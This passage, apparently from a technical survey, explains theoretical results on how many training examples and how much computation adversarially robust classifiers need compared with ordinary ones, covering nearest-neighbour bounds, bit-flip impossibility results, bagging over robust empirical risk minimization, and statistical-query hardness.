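Prach and Lampert also proved that an exponential amount of data is always enough, under mild conditions. Suppose every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, the adversary can change each coordinate by a limited amount, and some classifier has no robust errors when that limit is ε. With

37 · ⌈1/ε⌉^d

examples, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, the nearest-neighbour rule has an average robust accuracy of at least 99% against changes of up to ε/2. This rule copies the label of the closest training example.

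The proof measures the distance between two inputs by their largest difference in any coordinate. Inputs with different labels must be at least 2ε apart, or the adversary could move both to their midpoint. So if a training example lies within ε of a test input, the two have the same label. If the adversary changes the test input by less than ε/2, the changed input is within 1.5ε of that example and more than 1.5ε from every example with a different label, so its nearest neighbour has the correct label.

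To bound how often a test input has no training example that close, we divide the cube of possible inputs into ⌈1/ε⌉^d boxes with sides of length at most ε. A test input is safe if its box contains a training example. A box with probability p stays empty with a chance of at most e^(−np), so it adds at most p·e^(−np) to the error, which is never more than 1/(e·n). With an average of 37 training examples per box, the total is less than 1%.

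At ε = ¼, ten coordinates give about a million boxes, and the general bound is 39 million examples. With twenty coordinates, the bound is about 40 trillion. Only boxes that contain data contribute to the sum, so 37 examples per occupied box are enough. Photographs probably occupy a tiny fraction of the boxes, so the general bound far overstates the number of examples they need.

### When the prediction must match the true label

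In these tasks, an altered input keeps its original label. Gourdeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem for a single bit flip instead uses the true-label version, in which the true rule labels the altered input. Its proof generalizes the two-bit example. The theorem covers every class of rules on bit strings except trivial ones, which contain either one rule or two rules that differ on every input.

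The proof starts from two rules that agree on one string and disagree on another. If the first string is changed into the second one bit at a time, at some point a string z on which the rules agree must be followed by one on which they disagree. The proof then uses a distribution in which each bit that matters to either rule matches z, except with a tiny probability q. Almost every training example therefore matches z in all the relevant bits, and both rules give it the same label. An adversary can flip one bit of such an example to reach a string where the rules disagree, and any classifier's label for that string is wrong under one of the rules.

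If the strings have 100 bits, q is one in a billion and the learner sees a million examples, the chance that any relevant bit deviates in the training data is at most 10%. In the remaining cases, at least 90% of the total, the data contain no information about which rule is true. If a coin toss decides between the rules, every learner therefore has an average robust error of about 45% or more. Yet choosing the wrong rule gives a standard error of at most one in ten million. Gourdeau and colleagues let q shrink faster than any inverse power of the string length, so no polynomial number of examples is enough.

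This definition leads to impossibility because mistakes too rare to show up in the training data can still affect nearly every input. Without an adversary, a region where the classifier is wrong adds to its error in proportion to the region's probability, and training examples fall into the region at the same rate, so mistakes too rare to show up in the data add little to the error. But an adversary can move nearly every input into a region that has almost no probability of its own, and where training examples therefore almost never fall.

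The learner lacks labels, not computing power. In the construction above, it could identify the true rule by flipping one bit of a training example and asking for the label of the result. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) considers learners that may request labels for points near their training examples.

### A threshold of log n bits

Gourdeau and colleagues avoided the impossibility by assuming a smooth ("log-Lipschitz") distribution, in which flipping one bit of a string changes its probability by at most a constant factor. The uniform distribution is the simplest case. Under this assumption, they studied monotone conjunctions, the rules that output "yes" only if every bit on a list is 1. For strings of n bits, a polynomial number of examples is enough if the adversary can flip on the order of log n bits. If the number of bits it can flip grows faster than log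 n, no polynomial number of examples is enough, even under the uniform distribution.

The lower bound again compares two rules. Suppose the adversary can flip ρ bits. Each rule has its own list of 2ρ bits, with no bit on both lists, and outputs "yes" only when every bit on its list is 1. A random string satisfies a given rule with probability 1/4^ρ, so a training set much smaller than 4^ρ probably contains only "no" labels and fits both rules. But on more than half of all strings, at least ρ of the bits on the second list are 1. The adversary can set the rest to 1, which makes the second rule output "yes" while the first almost always still outputs "no".

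Calculating the probabilities shows that every learner with up to about 0.35·4^ρ examples has an average robust error of at least one eighth on such a pair. That is about 360,000 examples when the adversary can flip 10 bits, and 380 billion when it can flip 20. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* gives the general bound, 2^(κρ) examples for any κ below 2 and long enough strings. Ordinary learning of conjunctions takes a number of examples proportional to n. The robust requirement grows faster than that once the adversary's budget exceeds half of log₂ n, about 5 bits for strings of 1,000 bits.

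Below the threshold, an ordinary learning algorithm is enough if it aims for a much lower standard error. If two lists differ and the shorter one has k bits, the two rules disagree on at least one in 2^(k+1) random strings. So if a learner's standard error is below that rate, either it has found the exact list or its list and the true one are both longer than k bits. In the second case, a random string has zeros in about half the positions on each list, and an adversary with a budget well below k/2 can rarely turn them all into ones.

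When k is a few times log₂ n, the required standard error is a fixed power of 1/n, and reaching it takes polynomially many examples, though the power can be large. For strings of 1,000 bits and an adversary that can flip 10 of them, choosing k = 40 requires a standard error of about one in two trillion.

Gourdeau and colleagues extended the positive result to some decision lists, which are chains of "if, then, else" conditions. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* covers all decision lists whose conditions each involve at most a fixed number of bits. It also repeats the open question of whether every ordinary learner that needs only polynomially many examples can also withstand log n flips under the uniform distribution. The results for all the classes studied so far suggest that the answer is yes.

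Parities are even easier under the true-label version. Two parities that depend on different sets of bits disagree on half of all strings, so a learner with a standard error well below one half has found the exact rule and is correct on every string, however many bits the adversary flips. Conjunctions are harder because some pairs rarely disagree on random strings but can disagree after a few flips.

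*Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gives a broader but weaker lower bound. It applies to many high-dimensional distributions and to any class with two rules that rarely disagree. For random n-bit strings and an adversary who can flip ρ bits, the number of examples grows exponentially in ρ²/n, so the bound is informative only once ρ reaches about √n. For strings of 10,000 bits, √n is 100, while log₂ n is about 13.

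### Well-separated classes

Part of the data gap for Gaussian classes arises because the classes overlap, which makes the lowest achievable error higher under attack. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) remove this effect by assuming that some linear classifier has no robust errors. They argue that many real tasks that call for robustness have well-separated classes. They use the original-label version, with an adversary that can move each input by a distance of up to r.

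Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that for every learner and every number of examples n, there is a distribution on which the learner's expected robust error is at least a constant times d/n. The classes in this distribution can be separated by a margin of exactly r, so no linear classifier tolerates larger changes. On the same distribution, the maximum-margin algorithm, which picks the separating plane farthest from the nearest training examples, has an expected standard error of at most a constant divided by n. The number of examples needed to reach 1% robust error is therefore proportional to d, while the number needed to reach 1% standard error does not depend on d.

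Suppose two clouds of points in the plane lie on either side of an empty strip of width 2r. Many lines separate the clouds with perfect accuracy, including some that cross the strip at an angle, but only the centre line stays at a distance of r from both clouds. To find it, a learner needs points close to the edges of the strip, and the number of such points required grows with the dimension.

This gap depends on demanding the largest possible margin. Suppose that some plane still leaves a distance γ to every input after the adversary has made its worst move. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then use a version of the perceptron, an early algorithm for linear classifiers, with adversarial training built in:

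1. Take the next training example and find the allowed change that is worst for the current weights.
2. If the classifier gets the altered example wrong, add that example, multiplied by its label, to the weights.

The expected robust error is at most a constant times (D/γ)²/n, where D is the diameter of the data, including all allowed perturbations. Halving γ makes this upper bound four times larger. The upper bound becomes useless as γ approaches zero, which is the case where the lower bound applies.

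This formula does not contain d, but D can depend on it. If the adversary can change every coordinate by up to r, the perturbation set of a single input has a Euclidean diameter of 2r√d. The guarantee is then independent of d only if γ also grows in proportion to √d. In Prach and Lampert's task, by contrast, the gap remains exponential even if the adversary can move inputs by only a tiny fraction of the largest margin a robust classifier could achieve.

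Another way to relax the requirement is to tolerate failures on a small fraction of each input's perturbations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes classes for which this can lower the number of examples needed to the level of ordinary learning, even when the tolerated fraction is very small. The resulting classifier offers less protection against an attacker who searches for the remaining failures.

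### A cost that more data cannot remove

When classes overlap, an adversary can cause extra errors even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, separated these errors from those caused by learning from a finite sample. Their analysis is nonparametric, meaning that it does not assume a particular formula for the data, such as two Gaussian clouds. They assume only that the probability of label 1, written η(x), varies smoothly with the input x, and that inputs are spread fairly evenly over a cube.

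They compare a classifier's robust error with the lowest standard error that any classifier could achieve. The difference always lies between half of the following sum and the whole of it:

standard error above the minimum + boundary volume

The boundary volume is the probability that an input lies within the adversary's reach r of a point that the classifier labels differently. The adversary can obtain either label for such an input, so it can always cause an error. Without an adversary, the best classifier errs on the input with probability at most one half. The adversary therefore raises the probability of error on that input by between one half and one.

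Two numbers describe the task. The smoothness β is 1 if η changes at most in proportion to distance, and higher if η is smoother. The exponent α is higher if inputs with η close to one half, whose labels are nearly coin tosses, are rarer. When αβ is below 1, the best guarantee that any learner can give for the whole class of distributions is of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

The first term is the known optimal rate for ordinary classification. The second term does not depend on n, and Zhang and colleagues proved that for some distributions it remains even if the learner knows the distribution. When αβ is above 1, the second term is r.

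The second term comes from narrow stripes in which the more likely label changes. Inside a stripe of width h, η can differ from one half by about h^β, so a classifier that ignores the stripe adds about h·h^β to its error. A classifier that labels the stripe correctly has a boundary on each side, and the adversary can move inputs within r of a boundary across it, which adds about r to the error. The two increases are equal at h = r^(1/(β+1)), and a distribution can contain many stripes of this width.

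If the inputs have one coordinate and β = 1 and α = ½, the sum is n^(−1/2) + r^(3/4). At r = 0.01, the second term is about 0.03. Increasing the data from 10,000 examples to a million reduces the first term from 0.01 to 0.001 but doesn't change the second, so collecting more data eventually stops helping. These numbers omit constant factors.

Smoothness can also differ between directions. The first term then depends on an average of the smoothness over all directions, while the second, adversarial term depends only on the least smooth direction. Extra smoothness in the other directions speeds up learning but does not reduce the order of the adversarial term.

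Accuracy and robustness can also conflict here. In the one-coordinate example with r = n^(−1/2), the best robust guarantee is of order n^(−3/8), but a learner that also achieves the optimal rate for standard error can guarantee only n^(−1/3). The ratio of the second guarantee to the first grows very slowly, as n^(1/24).

Zhang and colleagues measure robust error against the best standard error, so their rates do not determine how fast a learner can approach the best robust classifier once the second term dominates. Their results do show that a large difference between standard and robust error is not by itself evidence of too little data.

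### A fragile cue beside a robust one

Most of the large data gaps arise in tasks where a fragile cue for the label is easy to learn and a robust one is hard to learn. In Prach and Lampert's task, the fragile cue is the tiny coordinate and the robust one is the pattern of large coordinates. Deleting the tiny coordinate would close the gap, but only by making accuracy require as much data as robustness. Learning φ is just as hard without an adversary, but it is unnecessary because the tiny coordinate is enough to predict the label.

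The other tasks are less extreme versions of this. When the classes are well separated, any separating plane gives perfect accuracy, but only one is robust at the largest margin. In the Gaussian task, a very noisy estimate of the centre is enough for accuracy, but robustness requires a more precise one. The trade-off that Zhang and colleagues identified does not come from a shortage of data.

Prach and Lampert point out that proofs of other obstacles to robustness, such as the need for more computation or larger models, often use the same design. For example, if φ depends on a short hidden key instead of being arbitrary, a moderate number of examples can be enough to identify φ, but finding the key still takes too much computation.

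For real data, the size of the gap depends on how much of a classifier's accuracy comes from fragile cues and how hard the robust cues are to learn. Prach and Lampert found that CIFAR-10 contains directions with very little variance that help ordinary classification, which makes some gap plausible for photographs. An exponential gap would also require the robust features to be as patternless as a random φ. People can recognize objects from a few examples, which suggests that these features are more regular than that.

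## Learning with no assumption about the data distribution

Schmidt and colleagues, as well as Prach and Lampert, proved that robustness can take far more data than accuracy for particular families of distributions. A distribution-free guarantee has to cover the worst distribution. In ordinary learning, returning the classifier with the fewest training errors comes close to the best possible guarantee. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues showed that RERM, the robust counterpart of this rule, can fail on a class of VC dimension 1, however large the training set is. They also gave a more complicated learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension, but their bound on the number of examples it needs could be exponential in that dimension. Two papers from 2026 lowered the bound to the level of ordinary learning.

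In this section, v is the VC dimension of the class. As before, d is the number of input coordinates, α is the error tolerance, and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

### A class that RERM cannot learn

Suppose 3,000 points, each with correct label 1, are so far apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. Montasser and colleagues' class contains one classifier for each way of choosing 1,000 of these points. Each classifier outputs 0 at one input in the perturbation set of each of its chosen points, but never at the point itself, and outputs 1 everywhere else. No two classifiers output 0 at the same input.

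This class has VC dimension 1. At most one of its classifiers outputs 0 on any given input, but labeling two inputs in every possible way would require two classifiers that output 0 on the first input, one that outputs 0 on the second and one that outputs 1.

Suppose the data are drawn uniformly from 2,000 of the 3,000 points. A learner needs no data to be accurate, since every classifier in the class labels all 3,000 points correctly. The class also contains a perfectly robust classifier, the one whose weak spots all lie near the 1,000 points that never occur. To find it, the learner has to work out which points those are.

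After 1,000 examples, the learner has seen at most 1,000 different points. At least half of the remaining points occur in the data, and the learner cannot tell which. A proper learner must return a classifier with 1,000 weak spots. Even if it keeps them all away from the points it has seen, on average at least 500 of them are near points that occur in the data. There are 2,000 such points, so its average robust error is at least 25%.

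The construction works for any number in place of 1,000, and Montasser and colleagues combined the classes for all sizes into a single class that still has VC dimension 1. For any proper learner of this class and any number of examples, there is a distribution on which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. RERM succeeds on any one of these distributions once it has seen every point that occurs, but no fixed number of examples is enough for all of them.

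An improper learner can avoid the problem by taking the majority vote of three different classifiers from the 3,000-point class. At most one of them outputs 0 on any input, so the majority vote is always 1. This constant classifier is not in the class, and it makes no robust errors.

The example is artificial, and for some familiar classes a single RERM is enough. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) defined the adversarial VC dimension as the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which a class can produce every pattern of robust successes and failures. If this dimension is finite, RERM succeeds with a number of examples roughly proportional to it. The 3,000-point class has an adversarial VC dimension of at least 1,000, although its ordinary VC dimension is 1.

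For linear classifiers in d dimensions, the ordinary and adversarial VC dimensions both equal d + 1 under the usual limits on perturbation size. This result settled a question that Schmidt and colleagues had raised. If the adversary can change k of the coordinates without limit, the adversarial VC dimension drops to d + 1 − k. Cullina and colleagues also constructed classes whose adversarial VC dimension is arbitrarily larger or smaller than their ordinary VC dimension.

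*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives a related condition. A proper learner exists if the class has finite VC dimension and so does the collection of regions, one per classifier, where an adversary can change the predicted label. The paper suggests, without proof, that most natural classes and perturbation sets meet this condition. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any practically interesting class of neural networks requires an improper learner.

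### Why the first general bound was exponential

Montasser and colleagues' general learner also takes a vote, but it chooses the voters carefully:

1. Run RERM on every group of training examples of a certain size, which is proportional to v. This produces a long list of classifiers.
2. Extend the training set to include all allowed perturbations of its examples. If every classifier on the list gives two perturbations with the same correct label the same answers, keep only one of them. A finite number remain.
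3. Apply boosting, a method that repeatedly adds a classifier that does well on the inputs the earlier ones got wrong. Continue until the majority vote is right on every remaining perturbation.
4. Reduce the vote to a smaller number of classifiers that still gives the right majority everywhere.

The number of classifiers left after the last step depends on the dual VC dimension, v\*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers reversed. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers whose labels take every possible pattern as the input varies. For cuts on a line, v\* is 1 because, given any two cuts, no input is above the right one and below the left one, so one of the four label patterns never occurs.

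The final vote has on the order of v\* classifiers, and about v training examples determine each one. The vote therefore depends on only k training examples, where k is on the order of v·v\*. There are at most nᵏ ways to pick k examples in order from n, so the learner could return at most nᵏ different votes. A vote with a robust error above α gets the other n − k examples right with probability below (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Once this probability is much smaller than 1/nᵏ, the learner is unlikely to return such a vote. That takes roughly k/α examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

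The bound is therefore proportional to v·v\*/α, again up to logarithmic factors. For linear classifiers, v\* is about the same as v, so the bound grows with v². In general, v\* can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1. For v = 10, this maximum is 2,047, which makes v·v\* 20,470, compared with 10 for ordinary learning. The learner is also far too slow to use, since it makes on the order of nᵛ calls to RERM. Montasser and colleagues asked whether a different learner or a better analysis could make the bound linear in v, and suggested considering bagging.

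### Bagging

Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same learning rule on many random resamples of the training data and lets the resulting classifiers vote. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, applied it to RERM. For each voter, the algorithm chooses a random length t between n/4 and n − 1 and draws t examples with replacement from the first t in the training set. It runs RERM on this resample, called a bootstrap sample, and adds the result to the vote. In the realizable setting, the robust error of the majority is at most a constant times

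(v + ln(1/δ)) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. A learner therefore needs on the order of v/α examples, plus a term for the confidence level.

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same bound a little later, with a different resampling scheme and proof. They also proved a bound for the agnostic setting. Both bounds are optimal up to a constant factor, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the adversary leaves every input unchanged, and it has matching lower bounds. Hanneke and Shaeiri developed their main technical ideas in a long exchange with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5, and Montasser used ChatGPT Pro and Codex to develop several of the ideas and proofs in his paper.

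### Why a vote succeeds where one RERM fails

An adversary facing a single classifier can look for that classifier's own weak spots. To defeat a vote, it must find one perturbation that fools at least half of the voters. Montasser expresses the difference as a change in the order of two operations. Write S for a random training set and h_S for the classifier that RERM returns on it. The two quantities are

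single RERM: average over (x, y) and S of 1[ some z in U(x) has h_S(z) ≠ y ]

vote: average over (x, y) of max over z in U(x) of Pr_S( h_S(z) ≠ y )

where 1[ ] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. In the first line, the adversary chooses z after seeing the classifier. In the second, it has to choose one z against all the classifiers that RERM might have returned. For the class with 3,000 points, the first quantity is at least 25% with 1,000 examples. The second can be close to zero, because each weak spot belongs to only one of an enormous number of classifiers.

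The second quantity is small for every class of finite VC dimension. Suppose that before the learner receives any data, the adversary chooses the perturbation φ(x) that will replace each possible input x. The learner then faces an ordinary learning problem in which the inputs are φ(x). RERM classifies every perturbation of its training examples correctly, including φ(x), so it makes no training errors on this problem. Standard theory bounds its average error by about v/n.

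The perturbation that fools the largest share of possible RERMs depends on the data distribution but not on the training set. The adversary could therefore have chosen it before the training set was drawn, so the ordinary bound applies. This argument fails for a single RERM, because the best attack on it depends on the training set.

In this idealized vote, each voter has its own fresh training set. A real learner has only one training set, so Montasser uses bootstrap samples to imitate fresh ones. A bootstrap sample omits any given example with probability about 1/e, or 37%, so a substantial share of the voters were trained without it. Montasser uses these voters to estimate how well the vote would perform on new data.

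### Counting the errors

Hanneke and Shaeiri use a simpler form of resampling, which they call binomial bagging. Each voter is trained on a random subset that includes each training example independently with probability ½. In the exact version, RERM runs once on each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the training set, and the final prediction is the majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the realizable setting uses a leave-one-out test. The test removes one example from a set of n, forms the vote from the others, and checks whether the vote misclassifies any allowed perturbation of the removed example. It does this for every example, and q is the number of failures. They show that if some classifier in the class has no robust errors on the n examples, then q is at most 60v for any examples and perturbation sets.

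For each failure, the proof fixes one perturbation that fools the vote, called the witness. It then counts how many of the 2ⁿ subsets lead RERM to misclassify these witnesses.

1. Half of all subsets omit a given example. If the vote fails on that example, at least half of these subsets give a classifier that is wrong on its witness. So at least a quarter of all subsets are wrong on any given witness, and the average subset is wrong on at least q/4 of them.
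2. It follows that at least one sixteenth of all subsets are wrong on q/5 witnesses or more. If fewer were, the average could not reach q/4.
3. Record for each subset which witnesses its classifier gets wrong. A class of VC dimension v can produce at most (e·q/v)ᵛ such patterns on q witnesses when q is at least v, by a standard result called Sauer's lemma. At least one pattern with q/5 or more errors must therefore come from many subsets, at least 2ⁿ / (16·(e·q/v)ᵛ).
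4. A subset that retains an example classifies all its perturbations correctly, including the witness. So every subset that produces this pattern must omit all the examples whose witnesses it gets wrong. At most 2ⁿ / 2^(q/5) subsets omit q/5 particular examples.

The two counts are compatible only if

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(e·q/v)ᵛ

The left side grows exponentially in q, while the right side grows only as a power of q. At q = 60v, the left side is 4,096ᵛ and the right side is about 16·163ᵛ, which is smaller for every v ≥ 1.

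For a class of VC dimension 1, there cannot be 60 failures. If there were, at least one subset in 16 would misclassify 12 or more witnesses. The class can produce at most 61 patterns on 60 inputs, so some single pattern would have to come from at least one subset in 976. Those subsets would all have to omit the same 12 examples, but only one subset in 4,096 does.

The test also bounds the error on new data. If all n examples come from the same distribution, the example left out is no different from a new one, so a vote trained on n − 1 examples has an average robust error of at most 60v/n. For v = 10, about 60,000 examples guarantee an average robust error of at most 1%. For a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a separate vote on the first t examples for each of a range of values of t, then take the majority of these votes.

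The calculation does not depend on the size of the perturbation sets, because each failure contributes only one witness. Earlier guarantees for perturbation sets with at most k members grew with log k. Montasser and colleagues' counterexample shows that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid such a factor.

The same counting method also shows when a learner can replace the vote with a single classifier from the class. Suppose that, for any collection of classifiers in the class, some member of the class agrees with the majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/p of the voters dissent. The smallest whole number p of at least 2 for which this holds is the projection number of the class. If it is finite, Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain a proper robust learner that needs on the order of

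(p·v·log p + ln(1/δ)) / α

examples. No finite p works for Montasser and colleagues' combined class. A large collection of its classifiers can agree almost unanimously everywhere, while every member of the class differs from the majority somewhere.

### When every classifier makes robust errors

In the agnostic setting, RERM may get some of its own training examples wrong, so an error no longer means that the example was left out of the training subset. A simple majority vote can also have up to twice the average robust error of its voters, because whenever the vote fails on an example, at least half of the voters fail on it too. This factor of two matters little when the average is close to zero, but if the best classifier has a robust error of 10%, it would allow an error of 20%.

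Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the share of voters that output 1 as a score. They build the score from roughly the first two thirds of the data and use the rest to choose the threshold above which the final classifier outputs 1.

Their analysis compares the examples that a voter retained with those it omitted. On the retained examples, RERM makes no more robust errors than the best classifier for the whole sample does on them. Errors on the omitted witnesses can exceed those on the retained ones only as far as the class can match a random pattern of omissions. For a class of VC dimension v, this excess is on the order of √(v·n) errors out of n. A more careful version of the argument gives the final bound. With R\* for the lowest robust error in the class and C for a constant, the learner's robust error is at most

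R\* + C·( √( R\*·(v + ln(1/δ))/n ) + (v + ln(1/δ))/n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. The square root disappears when R\* is zero, which leaves the realizable rate. For v = 100 and a million examples, ignoring C and δ, the learner comes within 0.01 percentage points of the best classifier if R\* is zero and within about 0.33 points if R\* is 10%. In the worst case over R\*, the number of examples needed is on the order of (v + ln(1/δ))/α², as in ordinary learning.

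Montasser also obtained an agnostic guarantee by running a boosting algorithm on top of the bagged vote. The guarantee's main error term is about ln n times √(v/n), and ln n is about 14 for a million examples.

### How many RERM calls a vote needs

Exact binomial bagging is impractical because even 100 examples have more than 10³⁰ subsets. Both papers show that a random sample of voters is enough. Montasser's algorithm needs on the order of v\* + ln(1/δ) voters. The dual VC dimension v\* matters because the adversary will exploit any input where the sampled vote differs from the full one, so a single sample has to reproduce the full vote's clear majorities at every input. Without an adversary, rare disagreements add little to the error, and a majority of three classifiers already achieves the optimal rate.

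Montasser proved that robust learners cannot avoid this dependence on v\*. For every v, there are classes with v\* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which any learner making fewer than v\* calls to RERM fails for some distribution. The learner's robust error on that distribution exceeds 20% with probability at least one third, even though a perfect robust classifier exists. This holds for training sets of any size and for any way of combining the classifiers that RERM returns.

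The simplest case has v = 1 and v\* = 3. Suppose a learner makes two calls and gets the classifiers f and g. The class contains an input with correct label 1 on which f is wrong and g is right, and an input with correct label 0 on which the reverse is true. On both inputs f answers 0 and g answers 1, so no rule for combining their answers can be right on both. With a third classifier the majority is always right, because in this construction at most one of any three classifiers is wrong on any input.

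In the construction for larger v, any group of up to 2ᵛ − 1 classifiers can be wrong on the same input. If the learner uses at most 2·(2ᵛ − 1) classifiers, there are again pairs of inputs with different correct labels where each classifier gives the same answer for both. Because the inputs are arranged at random, the learner can't tell which input in a pair has which label, and the class contains so many candidates that RERM is unlikely to return the perfect one. The average robust error is above 49%.

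The number of calls can therefore be 2,047 at v = 10 and about 2.1 million at v = 20. The lower bound applies to learners that access the class only through RERM, so a learner that uses the structure of the class directly might need fewer calls. For linear classifiers, v\* is about the same as v, and for networks of simple threshold units it is at most a fixed power of v. The calls in bagging can run in parallel, while the boosting in the 2019 learner has to proceed step by step. Separately from the number of calls, a single call is hard to compute for some classes.

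### How the bounds fit with the data gaps

Hanneke and Shaeiri summarize their result as "no additional distribution-free statistical cost". This is consistent with the large data gaps, because the guarantee compares the worst distribution for robust learning with the worst distribution for ordinary learning, which can be different, while the gaps compare the two kinds of learning on the same distribution.

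In the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues, a robust learner needs about √d examples, far fewer than the roughly d examples that the distribution-free guarantee requires for linear classifiers. One example is enough for standard accuracy only because this distribution is easy.

Under other distributions, the same class takes many examples to learn accurately. Suppose there are only d possible inputs, all equally likely, and each has a 1 in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere. A linear classifier can give these inputs any combination of labels, so the labels of some inputs give no information about the others. If the labels are random, a learner guesses wrong on half of the inputs it has not seen. To reach 1% error, it must see 98% of them. With a million coordinates, that takes about 3.9 million random examples, even with no adversary.

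The table sets three of the gaps beside the VC dimension of a class that contains a robust classifier.

| Task | VC dimension of the class | Examples for a 1% standard error | Examples for a 1% robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues: two Gaussian classes, a million coordinates, changes of up to 0.25 | about 1 million | 1 | about 16 |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues: linearly separable classes, attacks as large as the margin | d + 1 | does not depend on d | proportional to d |
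| Prach and Lampert: 26 large coordinates and one tiny one | about 67 million | 0 | about 260 million |

Robust learning needs far fewer examples than the VC dimension in the Gaussian task, but in the other two the number grows in proportion to the VC dimension, so those tasks are about as hard as the distribution-free bound allows. The gap between standard and robust learning is large in all three because standard accuracy takes far fewer examples than it would on the worst distribution.

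Prach and Lampert's task also shows that the guarantee depends on the choice of class. For accuracy alone, linear classifiers are enough. They have a VC dimension of 28 in 27 coordinates and include the perfectly accurate rule based on the tiny coordinate. But when the labels of the patterns are random, practically no linear classifier has a robust error much below 50%, so the agnostic guarantee for this class ensures only an error close to that. To include a robust classifier for every possible labelling, the learner needs the class of all functions of the 26 signs, which has a VC dimension of 67 million. The theorem compares robust and ordinary learning of the same class, so it does not account for the extra data that a richer class may need.

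Robust learning can also be easier than ordinary learning for particular perturbation sets. In an extreme case from Montasser and colleagues, the class contains all possible classifiers on an infinite set of inputs, and the adversary can replace any input with any other. Ordinary learning is impossible because the VC dimension is infinite. But only a constant classifier can be robust against this adversary, so in the realizable setting the learner can identify the right constant from a single example. The 2026 bounds depend only on the VC dimension and hold for all perturbation sets. Finding a simple formula for the number of examples that a particular class and perturbation set require is still an open problem.

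For large neural networks, the bound is too weak to explain accuracy on new images, let alone predict robustness. An image classifier of this kind has millions of adjustable weights and typically a VC dimension of at least that order, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem also does not imply that standard adversarial training needs no extra data, because that method produces a single network and so resembles one call to RERM. Hanneke and Shaeiri propose testing whether votes over adversarially trained networks generalize better. Their theorem gives a reason to try this, but it assumes that every voter is an exact RERM, and adversarial training only approximates one.

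## Tasks where a robust classifier exists but cannot be found efficiently

Hanneke and Shaeiri's guarantee limits the number of examples a robust learner needs, but not its computing time. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues argued that computing time could be the real obstacle. They proved that, for a broad set of tasks, a learner with unlimited time can find a robust classifier from relatively few examples whenever one exists. They also constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists but a large family of efficient algorithms cannot find one. Later work constructed tasks on which no efficient algorithm can find one, provided standard cryptography is secure.

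### Few examples with unlimited time

Suppose a learner has a finite list of N candidate classifiers, and at least one of them makes no robust errors. Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) then returns a candidate with no robust errors on the n training examples. A candidate with a robust error above α makes no robust errors on those examples with probability below (1 − α)ⁿ, so roughly ln(N)/α examples are enough to rule out all such candidates. For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates and a robust error of 1%, that is about 70,000 examples. Testing the candidates one by one would take up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer could finish.

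Bubeck and colleagues' theorem also covers lists whose best candidate makes some robust errors, and infinite families that a finite list can approximate. They applied it to data from generative models, neural networks that turn Gaussian noise into outputs such as pictures. For a network with m weights and ℓ layers, the number of examples needed is at most proportional to m·ℓ, up to a logarithmic factor.

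They took this as evidence that a lack of data does not explain adversarial examples. The evidence is modest for photographs, because a generator with a million weights and ten layers has an m·ℓ of ten million, far more than the number of images in CIFAR-10. The theorem also gives no small bound for Prach and Lampert's task, where the list must contain every labelling of 2^(d−1) patterns. Even the logarithm of its size is therefore exponential in d.

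### Algorithms that use only averages

It is notoriously difficult to prove that no efficient algorithm solves a problem, so researchers usually either assume that some well-studied problem is hard or prove a result for a restricted kind of algorithm. Bubeck and colleagues proved theirs for algorithms in Michael Kearns's statistical query (SQ) model.

A statistical query (SQ) algorithm receives averages over the data distribution instead of individual examples. Each query is a function that scores every labelled input between 0 and 1, and the answer is the average score, with an error of up to τ. For example, a query could measure the average brightness of one pixel in pictures of cats. A learner with ordinary data can answer T such queries using roughly T/τ² examples, so answering 100 queries to within 0.01 takes about a million examples.

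Most standard learning algorithms fit this description. Bubeck and colleagues list logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, as examples. Gradient descent fits because the gradient of the training loss is an average over examples, so each step amounts to a batch of queries.

The SQ model excludes nearest-neighbour classifiers and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, because both depend on individual examples. Excluding Gaussian elimination matters when the label is the parity of an unknown set of bits. Any two different parities agree on half of all strings, so an average gives almost no information about the set unless the query happens to test the right one. An SQ algorithm may therefore have to try an exponential number of sets. Gaussian elimination can treat each example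 as a linear equation and find the set from slightly more examples than there are bits.

### A task that statistical queries cannot solve

Bubeck and colleagues built their hard task from two distributions on a line, A and B. Each puts most of its probability in narrow intervals, and A's intervals alternate with B's. The averages of t, t², t³ and so on, up to a high power, are the same whether t is drawn from A, B or a standard Gaussian.

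The construction uses a small secret set of directions in d-dimensional space. Along each secret direction, one class follows distribution A and the other follows distribution B, and the two distributions lie in separate bands. In every other direction, both classes are Gaussian noise. A classifier built from the secret directions can check which bands an input falls into. The gaps between the bands add up over the directions, so the classes are far enough apart for this classifier to be robust. With unlimited time, a learner can identify the secret directions from a number of examples proportional to d.

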